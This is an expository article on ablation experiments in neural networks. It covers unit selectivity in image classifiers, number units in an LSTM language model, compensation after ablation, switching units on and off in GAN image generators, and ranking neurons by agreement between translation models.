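An experimenter first has to choose the value that replaces the unit's activation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared zero with the unit's mean activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Setting units to the mean did significantly more damage, so the other experiments used zero. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit often outputs exactly zero but may rarely output its mean. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) instead inserted activations that the network had produced for other inputs. These values are realistic, but the results depend on which input they come from, so the paper averages them over 15 inputs.

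The choice of performance measure matters at least as much. For example, a hypothetical scene classifier is tested on 100 pictures from each of 100 classes and gets 60% right. Its unit A fires for waterfalls, and its unit B fires for edges of all kinds.

| | Without unit A | Without unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in correct answers, waterfall class | −50 | −1 |
| Change in correct answers, other 99 classes | +10 | −59 |
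| Overall accuracy | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| Largest drop in any class | 50 points | 1 point |

Removing unit B lowers overall accuracy slightly more than removing unit A, but both units look dispensable by that measure. Measuring accuracy for each class shows that removing unit A ruins the network's ability to recognise waterfalls.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks generalise to new data while others only memorise their training data. They trained some networks on the true labels and others on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, then removed more and more units at random. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks trained on the same unshuffled pictures, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

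This made them doubt that good networks need highly specialised units. To test this, they defined a class-selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

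Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the change in the network's overall loss. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relationship with the damage caused by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. They suggested that selective units might even harm a network, and that methods such as activation maximisation "may be misleading". They noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as textures or parts.

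In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy for each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

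With 365 classes and 200 test pictures in each, the worst-hit class will show some drop in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer at random, as in the *Network Dissection* test, and removed random directions instead of units. This caused smaller drops in the worst-hit classes, so picking the worst of 365 results does not fully explain the damage from removing units.

They also removed units in groups, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

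Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it caused larger drops in accuracy on the class it hurt most. As in the invented example, a unit that serves one class out of many can contribute little to the average. With 365 equally common classes, even a unit whose removal took one class from 100% to 0% would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

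I don't think this settles the question for smaller datasets. Zhou and colleagues did not test networks with as few as ten classes, where losing a whole class can lower average accuracy by up to 10 points. The average hides much less in that case, yet Morcos and colleagues still found no positive relationship in CIFAR-10. One possible explanation is redundancy, as with the two tree units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a study by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the single-unit result but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many units were removed together.

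Removing units can affect some classes much more than others in small networks too. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed half the units in the first layer of a network that recognises ten Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 points for one character and changed by 0.4 for another. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) had reported that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

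### Which units a scene classifier needs

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, David Bau and colleagues used dissection to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They then removed each unit in turn to see which classes the network became worse at recognising. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

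They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the ranking could not simply reflect quirks of the test set. The class accuracy in the table measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, with equal weight on both, so guessing gives 50%. Guessing among all 365 classes gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Accuracy, ski resort or not | Accuracy, all 365 classes |
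|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, an accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means that it recognises only about 7%. Accuracy on the other classes hardly falls. The pattern was similar across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

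Units important to many classes also tended to match a labelled concept better than units important to one class or none. This helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to interpretability. A snow detector can help the network recognise several kinds of scene, which lowers its class selectivity even if it responds only to snow.

Bau and colleagues used the same units to study adversarial attacks, which change a picture too slightly for people to notice but make the network misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It reduced the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas in places where the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and to the false one. This suggests that the attack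 relies heavily on a few units, although it could have worked through small changes to hundreds. The result is partly to be expected, because an attack has to alter something the classification depends on.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

Ablation produced an even clearer case in a language model. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict words in Wikipedia. They wanted to know how it chooses between "greets" and "greet" in a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural.

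"The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models" set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Removing a unit consistently brought accuracy close to chance (50%) on the difficult sentences in only two cases. Removing unit 988 had this effect when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 had it when the subject was plural.

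| Start of sentence | Intact model | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy… | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car… | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars… | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car… | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars… | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

As with the bed unit, the damage shows up only if the experimenter tests the right cases. On a mixed collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so the researchers could have missed it without the constructed sentences.

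The model still handles short sentences because it has a second mechanism. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that encode the number of the most recent noun. These give the right answer when the subject is next to the verb and the wrong one when a noun of the other number comes between them. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did. The model therefore stores number both in single units and in a more distributed way, and each matters for different sentences.

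The researchers also worked out what controls when the two number units store and release their information. Each unit's input gate opens at a subject of the matching number, and its forget gate then stays close to 1 until the verb, which preserves the value. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, even when the sentence has another verb in between. Its connections to both number units are exceptionally strong, and they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. This evidence is much more detailed than that for the quote cell in the *War and Peace* model, because it covers what the units store, what controls them and what happens when they are removed. It is weakest for unit 1150. Removing that unit alone did not consistently bring accuracy close to chance, and the significant losses the researchers reported came from removing it together with other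 units that track sentence structure.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it developed during training. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

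With a negative α, selectivity increases the loss, so training discourages it. With a positive α, training encourages it.

For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell below normal only when selectivity dropped below 0.12. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was a twentieth of the usual level. Encouraging selectivity did much more harm, and at the strongest setting the ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

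A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Zhou and Bau found most of their object detectors in those layers, so some of the selectivity there may have moved into combinations.

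These results show that a network can classify well without very selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The penalty also targets selectivity for classes rather than concepts, so it might barely affect a snow detector that serves many classes. Timing seems to matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first epochs (passes through the training data).

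In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the same two researchers argued that many claims about single neurons are too vague to test. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they could exist without being useful. A better claim is that removing them lowers accuracy.

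Their strongest version makes two competing predictions. If single neurons matter, removing neurons that detect curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If combinations matter more, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron. Zhou and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the first prediction but do not test the second, because they removed random combinations rather than ones chosen to represent something.

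### When other parts seem to compensate

The rest of a network may also compensate for an ablation, making the removed part seem less important than it was. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. They compared the drop in the correct word's score with the layer's direct contribution to that score. For most prompts and layers the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large because later layers also depend on the missing output. In some examples a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. Later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less.

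Removing components one at a time can miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines a known circuit in GPT-2 Small in which three attention heads (the parts that make up an attention layer) are mainly responsible for the output and eight others can take over. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored only 0.603 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main three raised the score to 0.941.

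Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in an image network and finds that it depends on what the removed block had computed as well as on the size of the disturbance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair comes from the network following the same rules as before the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true", and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 3. Setting the first neuron to zero also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The later neuron seems to have compensated by 3, but it only applied the same rule to a different input.

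They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. They moved the activations of the most influential neurons in steps from the value for a true statement towards the value for a false one, or the reverse, rather than simply deleting the neurons. If a later component responded only to large interventions, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In 68 of 81 cases, the later component's contribution changed steadily with the size of the intervention, and 52 of these components worked against the influential neurons. Zero and mean ablation correspond to different points on this scale, depending on the input, which is another reason they can give different results.

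One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers measured this by swapping in the activations for the opposite answer, which is a stronger intervention than removal. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, removing only the neurons' information about the answer would account for a little over a quarter of the effect, which is still a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands. But the study covers a single task, and the researchers chose the later components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other kinds of compensation may work differently.

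## Switching neurons on and off in an image generator

An experimenter who removes a unit from an image generator can see what disappears from the picture. Removing a unit from a classifier changes its scores, but finding out what the unit contributed takes more work. In *GAN Dissection*, David Bau and colleagues removed units from a generator to test whether those that match trees or doors also cause the network to generate them.

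The experiments used Progressive GANs, a 2018 design. Each was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms, and turns 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. Most of the experiments changed layer 4, which has 512 units. Each unit's map in that layer has 8 × 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the picture.

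The later layers compute the whole picture from these activations, so the activations must contain the information about any tree in it. It was not yet known whether a small group of units carries that information.

### Matching units to objects in generated pictures

The dissection stage adapts the IoU score from *Network Dissection*. Nobody has labelled the generated pictures by hand, so a segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each of 336 object classes, 29 object parts and 25 materials.

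Bau and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, instead of keeping the top 0.5% of every unit's activations. They picked the threshold that maximises the ratio *I*/*H*, where *I* is the mutual information between the unit's mask and the concept's pixels, and *H* is their joint entropy. The ratio is 1 if the two cover exactly the same pixels and 0 if the mask gives no information about where the concept is. The mask can now be as large as the concept, so the fixed cut-off no longer limits the score.

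One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. It was one of 31 units in its layer that matched tables or parts of them. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas.

To check the labels, paid workers described the same 512 living-room units from their top-activating images. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and raters accepted 149 of those labels (96%). This is far above the 71% for the last layer in *Network Dissection*, but it covers only units on which people already agreed. In one of the five rejected cases, people saw mostly sofas in the top 20 images, while dissection found mostly ceilings across 1,000 images. The sofa label may describe only the unit's most extreme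 responses.

### Where the object units are

In the living-room generator, the first layer had no units that matched objects, apart from two that tended to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards most units matched materials, edges and colours. In a classifier, object units are most common in the last layers. A generator has to output pixels, so it makes sense that its object units come earlier.

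Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. One change gave the discriminator, the network that tries to spot generated pictures, statistics about a whole batch of pictures. This raised the number of different objects, parts and materials that units matched by more than 40%. Adding a step that normalises the activations at each position raised the number of matching units by a further 19%, whereas batch normalisation had reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. The generators' picture quality improved along with these counts, but three generators are too few to show that better pictures generally go with more readable units.

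### Measuring what a set of units causes

As in a classifier, a high IoU for trees does not show that a unit affects the output. In the intervention stage, the researchers therefore make two altered copies of each picture. In one, *x*ₐ, they set the chosen units to zero. In the other, *x*ᵢ, they set them to a constant *k*, which is each unit's average activation at positions where the object is present. The segmentation network then measures how much of the object, *s*, each copy contains. The average causal effect is the difference, averaged over many pictures and positions:

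δ = E[*s*(*x*ᵢ)] − E[*s*(*x*ₐ)]

Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the tested area. They cover 50% when the chosen units are on and 8% when the units are off, so the effect is 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42. To compare common objects with rare ones, the researchers divide the effect by the normal share, which gives 0.42/0.20 = 2.1.

Of the 42 points in this example, 30 come from adding trees and only 12 from removing them. A set of units that added the same 30 points but removed none would still score 0.30, so a high effect alone does not show that the generator normally relies on those units. Establishing that reliance requires the separate removal experiments.

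Objects tend to depend on several units. To avoid testing every possible set, Bau and colleagues give every unit a strength α between 0 and 1. If *r* is the unit's ordinary activation, the partly ablated value is (1 − α)*r* and the partly inserted value is α*k* + (1 − α)*r*. For a unit with *r* = 1, *k* = 4 and α = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 2.5. The procedure is then:

1. Start each α at the unit's IoU for the object, divided by the highest IoU in the layer.
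2. Sample positions where the object is present, and an equal number where it is absent but would appear if all units were set to *k*. For a rare object such as a door, most other positions would be uninformative.
3. Adjust the strengths by gradient descent to minimise −δ + λ‖α‖. The second term penalises large strengths, which keeps down the number of units involved.
4. Keep the 20 units with the highest α and set the rest to zero.

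Here is an invented layer of three units whose effects on trees simply add up, with λ = 0.2:

| Unit | IoU with trees | Starting α | Effect on tree area at full strength | Final α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

At the start, δ is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the penalty is 0.24, so the total to minimise is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. Unit A adds to the penalty but not to δ, so its strength falls to zero even though it matches trees best. At the end, δ is 0.26, the penalty is 0.23 and the total is −0.03.

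### Removing trees, windows and chairs

In the church generator, removing more tree units left fewer and smaller trees, while the buildings stayed in place. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* measured this with a simpler method that skips the optimisation and selects the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Removing them reduced the tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. That is a large effect for 4% of the layer, but nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

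Where a tree disappeared, the walls and windows behind it came into view. David Bau and his co-authors took this as a sign that the generator had computed parts of the building that would not appear in the finished picture. The later layers may instead fill the gap only after the tree signal is gone, using the surrounding building as context. Removing units in layer 4 does not distinguish between these explanations.

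Some objects were much harder to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, and in some scenes similar-looking objects, such as paintings, replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned how essential each object is to a scene, so it can leave curtains out of a conference room but not chairs. A more mundane explanation is that more units contribute to chairs, so switching off 20 is not enough. The living-room generator has 65 sofa units in one layer, so switching off 20 could easily leave sofas in the image. Switching off larger sets of units for every object would help to distinguish between these explanations.

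A single unit is even less likely to be enough. In a kitchen generator, the strongest activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator also produced large windows when that unit was inactive.

### Adding doors

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to fixed high values at a single position of the 8 × 8 map. The same values produced doors that differed in size, style, material and angle to suit the building. If a door was already there, it became larger.

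Whether a door appeared depended on where the door units were switched on. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window, and also appeared on brickwork, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The door units therefore only make a door more likely, and the rest of the activations determine whether and how it appears.

To see where the inserted signal was lost, the researchers measured how much it changed the activations in each later layer, relative to their usual size. The change grew from layer 4 to a peak at layer 12, and at layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows that part of the suppression happens in the later layers, but the researchers could not explain how.

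The drawing tool GAN Paint uses the same interventions to let users add or erase objects with brushes. Each brush controls 20 units, and the generator fills in the details. For example, when a user painted a dome onto a church, the dome replaced the steeple. Bau and colleagues describe the tool on their project page as one of the first image editors based on GANs.

### Units that cause visible flaws

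Generated pictures often contain flaws, or artefacts, such as smears and unnatural patterns. To find units responsible for them, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images, looked at the ten that most activated each unit in layer 4, and noted which units' images had obvious flaws. They picked 20 of the 512 units in about ten minutes.

They then removed these units and measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by an image classifier (lower is better). They also tried an automatic method that generates 200,000 images, takes the 10,000 that most activate each unit, and removes the 20 units whose images have the worst FID.

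| Units removed | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 27.14 |
| 20 chosen automatically | 27.6 |
| All 30 chosen by either method | 26.1 |

People judging realism preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when the researchers removed random units instead. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), the abstract of a talk on the same work, gives different figures, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and people preferring the repaired picture 79.0% of the time. The relative improvement in FID is similar, at 39% rather than 37%.

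The random control shows that the improvement depends on which units are switched off. However, the researchers measured FID on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so the improvement over all the generator's pictures is probably smaller. Only ten units were on both lists, yet switching off the units on either list gave almost the same FID. The ten shared units may cause most of the flaws, or different units may contribute to the same flaws.

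In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) tested the automatic method on three Progressive GANs and found it less reliable. They labelled generated pictures by hand and judged 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms to be flawed. They also trained a classifier to recognise flawed pictures, used it to estimate where the flaw was, and removed the units whose maps overlapped that region most. The final version of their method weakens such units in several successive layers instead of setting them to zero in one layer. The table gives the FID of 1,000 flawed pictures from each generator.

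| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed pictures, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap the flaws removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Such units weakened over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

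Removing the units with the worst FID improved the images of churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse than removing random units did. The comparison with the original study is inexact because Tousi and colleagues intervened in layer 6 and by default removed 20% of a layer's units, or about 100, compared with 20 units in the original. That could also explain why removing random units did harm here.

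Their examples show why a fixed list of 20 units can fail. Several units contributed to one texture flaw in the churches, and both automatic methods missed some of them. Removing 15 hand-picked units repaired the flaw. Removing more and more units doesn't solve the problem, because it also degrades the trees and the church itself. Even with the best method, human raters still found flaws in about half the pictures, and the method sometimes removed a flaw from a face by deleting the glasses.

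### Dependence on the segmentation network and the generator

All the object measurements rely on the segmentation network, and the version used in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects and 54.2% on materials. Some units also respond to things the network has no label for, such as the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture. When an older GAN produced distorted bedrooms, the network mistakenly detected sky and buildings in them. Bau and colleagues reduced such errors by ignoring units whose images had an FID of 55 or more, but the method therefore works best on generators that already produce realistic images.

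The causal results also come from Progressive GANs trained on scenes, and later generators have a different structure. StyleGAN2 converts its random input into an intermediate list of 512 numbers, from which it computes a separate style parameter to scale each channel. Many editing methods look for a direction in which to change this list, such as one that makes hair greyer. Moving along such a direction changes channels in every layer at once.

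Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, changed single style channels instead. For 16 of the 26 facial attributes they examined, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for grey hair they found exactly one such channel. They compared these edits with two direction-based methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, on gender, grey hair and lipstick. For the same change in the chosen attribute, the single-channel edits changed other attributes less.

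A direction does not necessarily give cleaner control than a single unit. But for the other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", Wu and colleagues found no single channel that worked and proposed looking for combinations of channels. Their results may also depend on what the generator depicts. In the face generator, 31% of the channels that act on feature maps consistently affected one region of the picture, such as the hair or mouth, compared with 8% in a bedroom generator.

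## Ranking neurons by agreement between networks, and steering translation

The work on image generators relied on a segmentation network to label trees and doors. Labels for text are expensive, and they cover only the properties that annotators chose to mark. Anthony Bau and colleagues therefore looked for important neurons in translation networks without using labels. They trained several networks and ranked each neuron by how closely neurons in the other networks matched it. They assumed that if separately trained networks learn the same thing, it probably matters for the task.

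### Do separate networks learn the same neurons?

The idea comes from vision research. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on the same photographs, starting each from different random weights. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Training does not fix the order of the units, so a detector that is unit 12 in one network could be unit 200 in another.

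Li and colleagues matched units using the Pearson correlation between their activations over many inputs. The correlation is 1 if two units' activations rise and fall in proportion, −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For each unit in one network, they found the most highly correlated unit in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched units to about 0.3 for the worst.

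Some pairs became much worse matches when every unit had to have its own partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a counterpart. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. Bau and colleagues tested in translation whether the shared units contribute more to the network's performance, which cannot be inferred from this finding.

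### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure, MaxCorr, is a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in any other network:

MaxCorr(*x*) = max |ρ(*x*, *y*)|, over all neurons *y* in all other networks

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation. The measure ignores the sign of ρ because an LSTM can represent the same property with high or low values, as the sentiment unit did when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network.

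MinCorr also starts with the neuron's best match in each of the other networks, but it keeps the lowest of these correlations. A neuron scores well only if every other network has something similar. Suppose there are three networks, and we want to rank two neurons from the first:

| Neuron | Best match in network 2 | Best match in network 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
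| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

MaxCorr ranks neuron A first because one network has a near-copy of it. MinCorr ranks neuron B first because both networks have a reasonable match for it.

Both measures can miss information that another network spreads over many neurons. If neuron C equals the sum of ten uncorrelated neurons in network 2, each with the same spread of values, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32. The third measure, regression ranking, finds the weighted combination of all the neurons in another network that best predicts the neuron, and ranks neurons by the size of the prediction error. Neuron C's error would be zero, so it would rank first.

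The fourth, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), ranks directions instead of neurons. It first applies principal component analysis to each network's activations and keeps enough components to account for 99% of their variation. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which activations correlate most strongly. It repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and ranks the directions by their correlations.

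*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) later averaged the neuron correlation over all the neurons in a layer to measure how similar two layers are. Dalvi and colleagues also used the ranking of single neurons, alongside a ranking based on linguistic labels.

### Erasing the shared neurons

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and the other three reproduced the English input. The three models in each group learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. Each model was an LSTM encoder-decoder with two layers of 500 neurons. Because all 18 encoders read English, the researchers could give them the same sentences and compare their activations word by word.

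They then set more and more of an encoder's neurons to zero, starting from either the top or the bottom of a ranking, and measured translation quality with BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many single words and runs of two, three and four words a translation shares with a human reference, and penalises translations that are too short. If the reference is "the committee supported the efforts" and the system writes "the committee supports the efforts", four of the five words match, but only two of the four adjacent pairs and none of the longer runs.

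The table shows the losses in an English-Spanish model.

| What the researchers erased | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|
| Top 50 neurons (10%) by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression | 15 to 20 points |
| Bottom 50 neurons by the same rankings | 2 to 3 points |
| Top 5 SVCCA directions (1%) | 15 points |

Erasing 50 SVCCA directions made the model translate poorly. Erasing a direction is not equivalent to erasing a neuron, though, because it can change the activations of all 500 neurons. In the other language pairs, the neurons MaxCorr ranked highest also mattered more than those it ranked lowest.

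These results support the premise, but agreement may not be the only reason for the gap. Correlation does not depend on how large a neuron's activations are, whereas setting a neuron to zero disturbs the decoder more if its activations are usually large. A comparison with neurons ranked by activation size would show how much agreement adds. The researchers erased neurons only after the encoder had read the whole sentence, when other neurons could still hold some of the same information, as in the tests that left out the sentiment unit. The losses may therefore understate how much the model depends on the top neurons.

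Training 18 models takes a lot of compute, but the method may work without them. Bau and colleagues also ranked neurons by comparing a finished model with earlier saved versions of itself. For the English-Spanish model, 34 of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the ranking based on other models, and for the English-Arabic model, 33 were.

### What the top neurons respond to

Many of the top neurons track the current word's position in the sentence. In the English-Spanish model, position accounts for 92% of the variation in neuron 464's activation and 88% in neuron 342's. Eight of the top ten neurons by MinCorr are mainly position neurons, compared with three of the top ten by MaxCorr. This makes sense because every encoder can use position, whatever the target language. Regression and SVCCA favour neurons or directions that depend on which word the encoder is reading. Bau and colleagues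 suggest that networks spread information about the word over many neurons because a word has several linguistic properties at once.

A neuron for Spanish gender shows how the first two measures differ. Neuron 269 is strongly positive for "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative for "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. English marks no gender on these words, so the encoder must have learned it from the translations. The neuron ranks 14th by MaxCorr but is not in the top 20 by MinCorr. A model that translates into Chinese does not need to represent Spanish gender, so it probably has no neuron that closely matches this one.

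The researchers used labels only afterwards, to check what individual neurons respond to. They fitted a bell curve to a neuron's activations for each class of word, such as words inside and outside parentheses, and assigned each word to the more likely class. They scored these assignments by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

For words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, the best neuron in the English-Spanish model scored 0.66 and the second-best 0.23. Across the 15 translation models, the best neuron scored between 0.35 and 0.81. In most of them it scored much higher than the second-best, so this information seems to be fairly concentrated in one neuron, as with the bracket cells that Karpathy and colleagues found. In 12 of the 15 models, the parenthesis neuron ranked in the top 30 by MaxCorr.

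A tense neuron in an English-Arabic model scored 0.66. It was positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published". It also classified the irregular verb "held" correctly, so it did not rely only on the ending "-ed". But it was weakly positive for the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like many present-tense verbs.

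In seven of the other 14 translation models, the neuron that correlated most with this one was also its own model's best predictor of tense. The matches were weaker in the Chinese models, perhaps because Chinese verbs do not mark tense. Matches were also weak in the models that copy English, which Bau and colleagues took as a sign that tense neurons emerge only when a network has to translate. But in one of the three copying models, the matching neuron scored 0.51 and was the model's best predictor of tense, which does not fit this explanation.

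Ranking without labels can also reveal neurons that nobody would think to look for. One neuron responded strongly to numbers at the beginning of a sentence but not elsewhere, so it seems to detect numbered list items.

### Changing a translation through its neurons

If a neuron carries information about tense, changing its activation should change the tense of the translation. Bau and colleagues wanted to use this to correct bias. Turkish has a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she", and Google Translate used to render it as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. If a user knows the person's gender from another source, the system could be made to use the right pronoun.

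They tested the idea as follows:

1. Label words in the English sentences and their reference translations by tense, number or gender.
2. Use an alignment program to find which word in the translation corresponds to each English word.
3. Rank the encoder's neurons by how well each predicts the property of the translated word.
4. For each English word with the original property, set the top one or more neurons to a new value α and run the decoder.
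5. Count a success if the program aligns the English word to a translated word with the desired property.

Step 3 ranks neurons using labels. Agreement between networks helped show that such neurons exist, but was not used to choose which ones to change.

The paper defines the new value as

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the original property, μ₂ is its mean for the desired property, and β controls the strength of the change. With a positive β, this formula moves the neuron in the wrong direction. Suppose a neuron averages −0.2 for past verbs and 0.3 for present verbs. To change past to present with β = 0.5, the formula gives −0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.45, which is further from the present-tense mean than before. It reaches that mean only when β is −1.

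The paper probably swapped the two labels. If μ₁ is the mean for the desired property, β = 0 gives 0.3 and β = 0.5 gives 0.55, so a larger β pushes the neuron further past its target. The mistake probably does not affect the results, since the researchers measured success at a range of values for α.

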